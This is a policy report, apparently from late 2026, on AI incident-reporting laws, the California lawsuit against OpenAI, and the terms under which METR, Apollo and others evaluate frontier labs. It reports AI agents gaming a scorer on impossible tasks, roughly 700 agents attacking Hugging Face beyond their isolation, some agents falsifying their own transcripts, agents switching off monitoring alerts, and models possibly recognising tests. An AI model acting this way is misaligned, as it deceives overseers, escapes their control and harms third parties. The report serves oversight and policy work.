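Secrets have also leaked from the committees. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unclassified but confidential draft report. In 2018 the committee's former head of security pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with journalists.

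Rockefeller's experience shows that it is not enough to inform eight people divided equally between the parties, even though they seem almost ideal recipients because they are few and no single leader controls them all. Legislators have little chance of recognising a problem if they may not ask an expert whether a model's safeguards work, and they cannot expose it if they may not take it to anyone. For AI, each recipient would need at least one cleared technical adviser and a specified place to take an objection, such as a court or an evaluator with the power to inspect the company.

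The precedent also fits AI companies less well than intelligence agencies. Congress can threaten the CIA's budget, but it does not fund most of what an AI developer does. With few exceptions, the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's secret does not become classified just because it is dangerous. A cleared body for AI would therefore need its own law to make companies report and to stop recipients from passing reports on.

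Congress has no such body yet. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are resisting one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot compel a company to hand over anything.

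### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

OpenAI therefore did not know about the problem for roughly two months. A reporting law could not have shortened that delay directly, because a company cannot report a problem it has not noticed, but better monitoring might have. After discovering the problem in August, OpenAI took somewhere between 10 and 40 days to give notice. That is longer than New York's 72-hour deadline whatever the exact discovery date, and longer than California's 15-day deadline if OpenAI found the problem before August 26.

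Yet neither deadline would necessarily have helped Australia. New York's law was not in force. In California, an incident in which an agent reads private files without causing death or injury falls outside most of the definition of a critical safety incident. Even if OpenAI had reported it to the Office of Emergency Services the same day, Australia might still not have been told, because SB 53 allows state officials to forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies but does not mention foreign governments. Ordinary data breach laws may have required more, but the frontier AI laws were written to warn a developer's own regulator.

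Foreign victims of an internal model would be better protected if the developer had to notify anyone whose systems the model entered, within a fixed time of discovering the intrusion. The developer would have to reveal almost no secrets, because victims need to know which files the model opened and how it got in, but not how the developer trained it.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

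His complaint does allege failures of disclosure. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it obstructed the state's investigation. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It answered the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms.

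OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for something every major AI lab had encountered. The complaint gives some support to his claim of transparency, because part of its evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In October, for example, the company reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

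The complaint's two claims rest on California's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, a much older doctrine covering harm to a whole community, rather than on SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court-ordered changes and any profits from the alleged misconduct. An unfair-competition claim can be based on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still matter. But the choice of claims is consistent with how little SB 53 requires here. A developer could lose control of its agents many times without owing the state an incident report, as long as nobody was killed or injured and no other part of the definition of a reportable incident applied.

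When the state asked, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta then put the disclosure in a public court filing. After seeing that, lawyers for other developers may advise their clients to tell prosecutors as little as possible.

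Aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use those reports to punish them. AI developers might be franker with an agency that collects reports to learn from them and leaves prosecution to others. The protection should not cover a company that hides an incident or lies about it, and a court would still need access to the facts in serious cases. If the complaint is accurate, even a subpoena produced mostly redacted or already public material, so a promise of confidentiality would also require a judge who can quickly order the rest to be handed over.

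### Thieves could steal the government's copy

Developers can reasonably object that governments are poor at keeping secrets. In 2023 Chinese hackers read emails of the US commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. An AI agent got into Australia's Medicare files. A state emergency agency has less experience with foreign spies than a national government, although SB 53 requires it to restrict reports on internal use to staff who need them.

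A thief would gain fairly little from the quarterly summaries that California requires, because they don't have to include model weights, training methods or monitoring code.

Officials can reduce the risk further by reading the most sensitive material without taking it away, as members of the intelligence committees do. The developer would keep the full report on its own premises, and the agency would hold only a summary and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. California's five-year rule for redacted documents already follows part of this approach. But officials would depend on the company to let them back in, so the law would have to give them a right of access.

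Requiring officials to read on site would not fully protect a detailed account of what is speeding up a company's research, because one official with a good memory could repeat the main idea elsewhere.

### The executive could be the danger

A president or governor who alone receives the reports could use them to find out which company has the most powerful hidden model, then demand private use of it. Confidentiality would protect the person misusing the information. This worry is plausible because the Senate inquiry that led to the creation of the intelligence committees found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had allowed agencies to handle what was essentially political intelligence.

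California's SB 53 offers slightly more protection against abuse than it seems to. The Office of Emergency Services answers to the governor, but voters elect the attorney general separately, and either office can pass incident reports to the legislature. The equivalent federal arrangement would provide much less independence because the president appoints the attorney general. Even so, SB 53 only permits California officials to share the reports. Requiring them to do so would do more to prevent abuse than adding another executive agency to the list of recipients.

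Legislators sometimes expose what an administration of their own party has kept quiet. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. The department normally keeps such licences confidential. The release informed public debate about export policy, but it also revealed the business plans of named companies, the kind of disclosure developers fear from Congress.

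No rule can provide the first of these without some risk of the second. A law could limit the damage by giving legislators all the facts about control and access, but sending the technical evidence only through cleared advisers. It should also send each report to the senior members of both parties at the same time. The minority party usually cannot issue a subpoena on its own, so if legislators receive reports only on request, those with the strongest reason to read them may never see them.

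## What evaluators have learned from confidential access

Private evaluators cannot compel a developer to show them anything, but some developers have shown them far more than the state laws require. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from METR. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave outsiders little protection. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had signed nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and did not want the work called an audit. Since 2025 it has completed several engagements with better access and published the results. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it free use of their models.

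### Checking a company's own argument

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

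A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to correct a mistake in its report. Models often write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises bad reasoning there, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Anthropic does not seem to have been hiding anything, and METR later attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company.

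METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought that Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad goals without writing about them. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions or directly verify the company's estimates of "effective compute", the computing power needed to match a model's performance using a fixed set of methods. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of them, so the public got a better risk report but saw fewer of its original faults.

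METR solved that problem when it reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. It published separate reviews of the draft it received on February 11 and the revised version of March 3. METR (2026) recommended the first review to readers because it covered the original draft, before revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

This time Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and the internal critique, and replied to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but raised two major objections: the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had little convincing evidence of what the model could not do.

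Much of that evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But its system card showed that three had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so. The system card was public, so anyone could have made this criticism.

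METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A model used only inside the company has no such public record, so evaluators need stronger evidence from the developer to reach the same conclusion.

### Judging what a company removes

METR judged Anthropic's redactions in both reviews by four criteria:

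- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons for removing it
- **Balance:** whether the company had weighed its legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency
- **Materiality:** whether the missing passages mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would have said that removing the fifth protected the company's operational security as well as public safety. It thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could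 have released part of one passage with little downside.

The 2025 review led to a more useful change. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR recommended at least summarising it. Readers of the published report then learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute. They still could not see the number, but they knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

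These criteria apply only to passages that a company writes and then removes. Anthropic also privately sent METR information that never appeared in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether it should have. In one case, METR dropped an objection after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. The public learned that an explanation existed but not what it was. A company that wanted to avoid criticism of its redactions could leave awkward facts out of the report and share them only in private.

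Anthropic could also redact METR's own review and, because the process was still a pilot, veto its publication. It made little use of these powers, though METR did reword one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between models. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared.

### Four companies at once

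In both reviews, Anthropic chose the argument and METR criticised it. METR made its own assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had between February 16 and March 16, including the models' unedited chains of thought. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

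METR wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish, and could ask METR to remove a fact or to publish it without naming the company. METR then wrote the public report, and no company had the right to approve it. Each company saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

The public version opens with a redaction statement in which METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A reader who trusts METR can therefore rely on the conclusions, but cannot tell how much evidence is missing.

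METR mainly investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. Companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could fail. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

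This was valuable information about models the public could not test, and it covered several competitors at once. But the terms protected the companies from embarrassment. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a legislator would learn little from the report about which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

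The assessment also covered only one month. METR had found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, which was after the assessment period ended. In July, agents given impossible tasks misbehaved much more seriously.

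### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym at the time, a test in which they had to break into pieces of software using a specified flaw. The test's makers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks tried to cheat the automatic scorer instead.

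Roughly 1,200 of the agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

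About 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

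| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the evaluators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. | Little with confidence, because they did not know how complete the transcripts were. |
| August 5–6 | More time with the same material, and answers about how OpenAI had selected it. | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. |
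| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. | They now had most of the activity, and could trace how the agents organised their work. |

After the first visit, METR asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if METR could explain in the report what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the rest would take much longer. To test how much they were missing, the evaluators then took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the evaluators could match only three of those to authors in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, estimated that the evaluators had data on roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to see a fuller set.

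That set changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. It found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case it saw was an obvious, small test. Had the investigation ended after two days as planned, the public report would have relied on a selection of records without warning that agents had tampered with some of them. METR could discover the discrepancy because it had the message board to compare with the transcripts. It had no comparable second record for Anthropic's effective compute figures in 2025.

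### What the public learned about the attack

METR and Redwood published their report on August 26. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 agents the evaluators found with an earlier belief that only one or two had been involved. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own account the same day. The evaluators had not seen that account beforehand, and checking it was not part of their agreement.

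OpenAI could redact any confidential information apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the internal model. METR says in its redaction statement that it noted in the report every removal important to the report's conclusions.

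The larger omissions came from the agreed scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. The evaluators also did not investigate how agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did and why, but could not determine whether OpenAI had made another attack less likely, which is what an overseer would most need to know when deciding whether to let the company resume.

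METR also acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. In response to OpenAI's feedback, it corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its claims and praises OpenAI for providing more data when asked. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without the worry about future access, and a report can make a company look better than it should even if every claim in it is accurate.

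### Reading a million messages

Three evaluators could not read all the evidence in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The evaluators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. METR says it had to defer substantially to these agents and probably missed some of their errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another described an agent's malicious action without making clear that it was malicious.

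GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not catch it lying in its analysis but could not rule that out. A model from another company would have provided an independent check, but using one over the internet would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have avoided this, though it might have been worse at the work.

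More human evaluators would help too, since without them wider access may simply produce more evidence that no human reads. But they are hard to find. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

### Whether the secrets stayed secret

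There is no public evidence that any of these engagements leaked a developer's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes strict precautions. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers who work on an evaluation see what the model writes. Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. METR also warns in its rules that even denying it has access to one model can give something away, because people may notice when it declines to deny access to another.

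METR still had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models through METR's account, and they used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner partly because its own experiments regularly use large amounts of computing power (METR, 2026). The researcher whose system the attackers entered had no access to confidential models or information.

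The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to reach a database of unpublished test data. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly put some material from sensitive models in it. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took confidential data.

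METR then hired a security lead, closed old systems and separated its public services from its internal ones. Its good record is encouraging, but it covers one organisation over a short time. The May incident also shows that an ordinary filing mistake can expose a secret even when the rules are good. The Hugging Face investigators reduced that risk by working on OpenAI's premises.

### When a developer doesn't cooperate

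All of this depended on developers agreeing to take part. The Frontier Risk Report did not cover xAI or any Chinese developer. Since September, some companies have agreed contracts with embedded evaluators. These may make access more regular, but a company can still decline to sign one.

Even when a developer cooperates, the public may have to take a lot on trust. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the access taught them something. But METR warned that, because of Anthropic's redactions, the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

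A dishonest developer would be harder to catch. When METR published its 2025 review, it said it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Comparing the message board with the transcripts has since shown one way to check a developer's evidence, but OpenAI supplied both and wanted the investigation to succeed. A company with something to hide could edit both records, or agree only to questions it could safely answer.

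The four engagements examined models that misbehave on their own. None tested the danger that most worries Forethought, which involves executives with unmonitored access or models with secret loyalties. An evaluator looking for either would have to expect false answers from company leaders, and would need employees willing to contradict them.

METR tried a small version of this in 2025. It asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat service and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account did not substantially differ from the company's.

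## Who decides what evaluators may publish

METR negotiated each of its earlier engagements separately, and each time the developer could keep some confidential facts out of the public report. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further, promising to admit embedded evaluators and let them reach and publish their own conclusions. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff or internal systems. Since then the companies and the evaluators have been arguing about how the promise applies when a conclusion depends on a trade secret.

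### Two promises and a one-page accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise of access for outside evaluators on September 12 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would take agreements between rival companies and then between governments, but Anthropic could let evaluators in on its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators such as METR would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding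 merely because it was unfavourable.

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI then said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, while companies should be able to protect sensitive information. These aims conflict whenever a finding depends on sensitive information.

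Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one set of pre-release tests in which evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. They therefore did not have full editorial independence. The company also wrote its own summary of their main findings.

At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the signatories did not specify how to carry it out. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with far less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

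### What the companies asked for in private

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both still wanted strict editorial control on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

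Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

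The accounts may be compatible. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8, so Anthropic may have been describing terms that were only a few days old. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often ask for such clauses, but they can prevent an evaluator from publishing the evidence for its conclusions, even if it has complete freedom over the conclusions themselves.

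The fear of leaks is reasonable, because some valuable methods are simple enough to explain in a conversation. METR already sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small group inside the organisation may see. But a developer cannot check whether an evaluator who moves between two companies repeats at the second what they learned at the first.

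The two proposed remedies would have different drawbacks. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but with the observer in the room, few engineers would complain that a manager had ignored a warning. A ban on working at two companies would interfere less with interviews, but METR already struggles to hire enough researchers, and someone who has studied monitoring at one company can more easily notice what is missing at another. Applying the ban to individuals rather than whole organisations would preserve some of that knowledge. METR has since signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company can have insisted on an organisation-wide ban.

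### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators set out their own terms in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators want independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, they also say that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

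A company that dislikes a report can retaliate without saying so, by inviting a different evaluator next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them. METR has admitted that a related worry, about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders, affected how it drafted the Hugging Face report.

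METR made more detailed proposals. In July, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, METR published an outline of which questions investigators should answer after such an incident, what access they might need and how they should share the results. The investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. On October 14, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions or limits on access.

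Private interviews would exclude the observers that the companies had discussed. The request for timely publication matters because a company that cannot veto a report might still delay it until the model is no longer used.

In October, METR also described what evaluators would need to assess unreleased models. Ideally, they would have access to the company's code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones). This would include the training code and simulation tools.

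### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices.

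Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the same three subjects as examples, but includes only "certain" details of architecture. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

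METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval and challenge redactions in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

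Starting a new evaluator with little access makes sense, because Anthropic does not yet know how well the evaluator keeps secrets. Requiring its approval to publish is harder to justify, because a right to redact specific secrets would protect them just as well, while a right of approval also lets the company suppress a report that contains none. Anthropic also decides which evaluators move up a tier, so a first-tier evaluator has a reason to avoid annoying it.

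The ban on discussing model architecture could be the most important limit on METR's access. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic excluded the subject because it considered the risk of leaks high. But three former OpenAI safety researchers told the newspaper they had warned the company about possible new architectures that could speed up progress while making models harder to understand or control. Evaluators depend heavily on reading a model's chain of thought. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR might find out only when the transcripts became less informative.

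Anthropic could narrow this gap by telling METR whether a model can do long stretches of reasoning that never appear in the transcript. METR could then plan its tests accordingly, and Anthropic would not have to describe its designs.

The narrow categories also do not cover all of METR's work at Anthropic. The company had a much wider right to redact METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

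Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The inspectors work for the government, and the banks cannot choose or remove them. American bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, but their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR can tell the public about a danger but cannot make Anthropic fix it, so the right to publish matters more for METR than for a bank examiner.

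### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

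Apollo has the most fully described terms, which thezvi quotes at length. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether a model could secretly work against its developers. They will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Difficult tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

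Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about scope. METR had already published the results of a three-week exercise in October,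 in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI redacted some of their findings.

Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. It cannot share results about internal-only models with the public, which has no other way to check those models. The two organisations plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

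Goodfire will study what happens inside models as OpenAI trains them. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's researchers are its main audience.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week in September. Apollo can publish this if it finds logs that show it. Otherwise, if OpenAI will not confirm the claim, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

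The confirmation rule is sensible because employees can be wrong, as Anthropic was in 2025 when it described its chain-of-thought training to METR. A formal confirmation also puts a statement on record, which makes lying riskier for a company. But asking for confirmation reveals to OpenAI that someone has talked, and if only a few people knew about the monitor, managers could probably guess who. The rule will probably cause the most trouble when Apollo asks how executives use a model or whether a manager ignored a warning, since documents may not contain the answer.

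### The terms side by side

Terms can differ as much between two evaluators at one company as between companies.

| | SecureBio at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What it needs for one narrow review | Hardware, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
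| Exclusions | Anything outside the review | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property |
| Duration | One review, with possible extension | Amodei pledged permanent access | Four months |
| Right to publish | Only with Anthropic's approval | Without approval | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
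| Redaction | Anthropic can withhold approval of the report | Narrow categories only | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to contest redactions | Only from the second tier up | Can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo and METR have similar rights to publish, despite their different access. Both can publish unfavourable findings and tell readers when a redaction matters. They differ more in what they can discover. METR's staff at Anthropic may come across a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope of an assessment, while Apollo will mainly examine what OpenAI has agreed to show it.

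### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds that plausible but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, which the company did not mention. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That question is especially important because California's lawsuit accuses the company of misleading the public about its controls.

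Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each research team member. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws partly on an NPR report, says assessors may have substantive conversations only with employees on a pre-approved list and must involve OpenAI's management before talking to anyone else.

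During his last week at OpenAI, the researcher Mikita Balesni saw outside auditors bargaining with the company for small improvements in access. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he recalls that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already made a public commitment.

OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The company describes the current agreements as a first phase. It says the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

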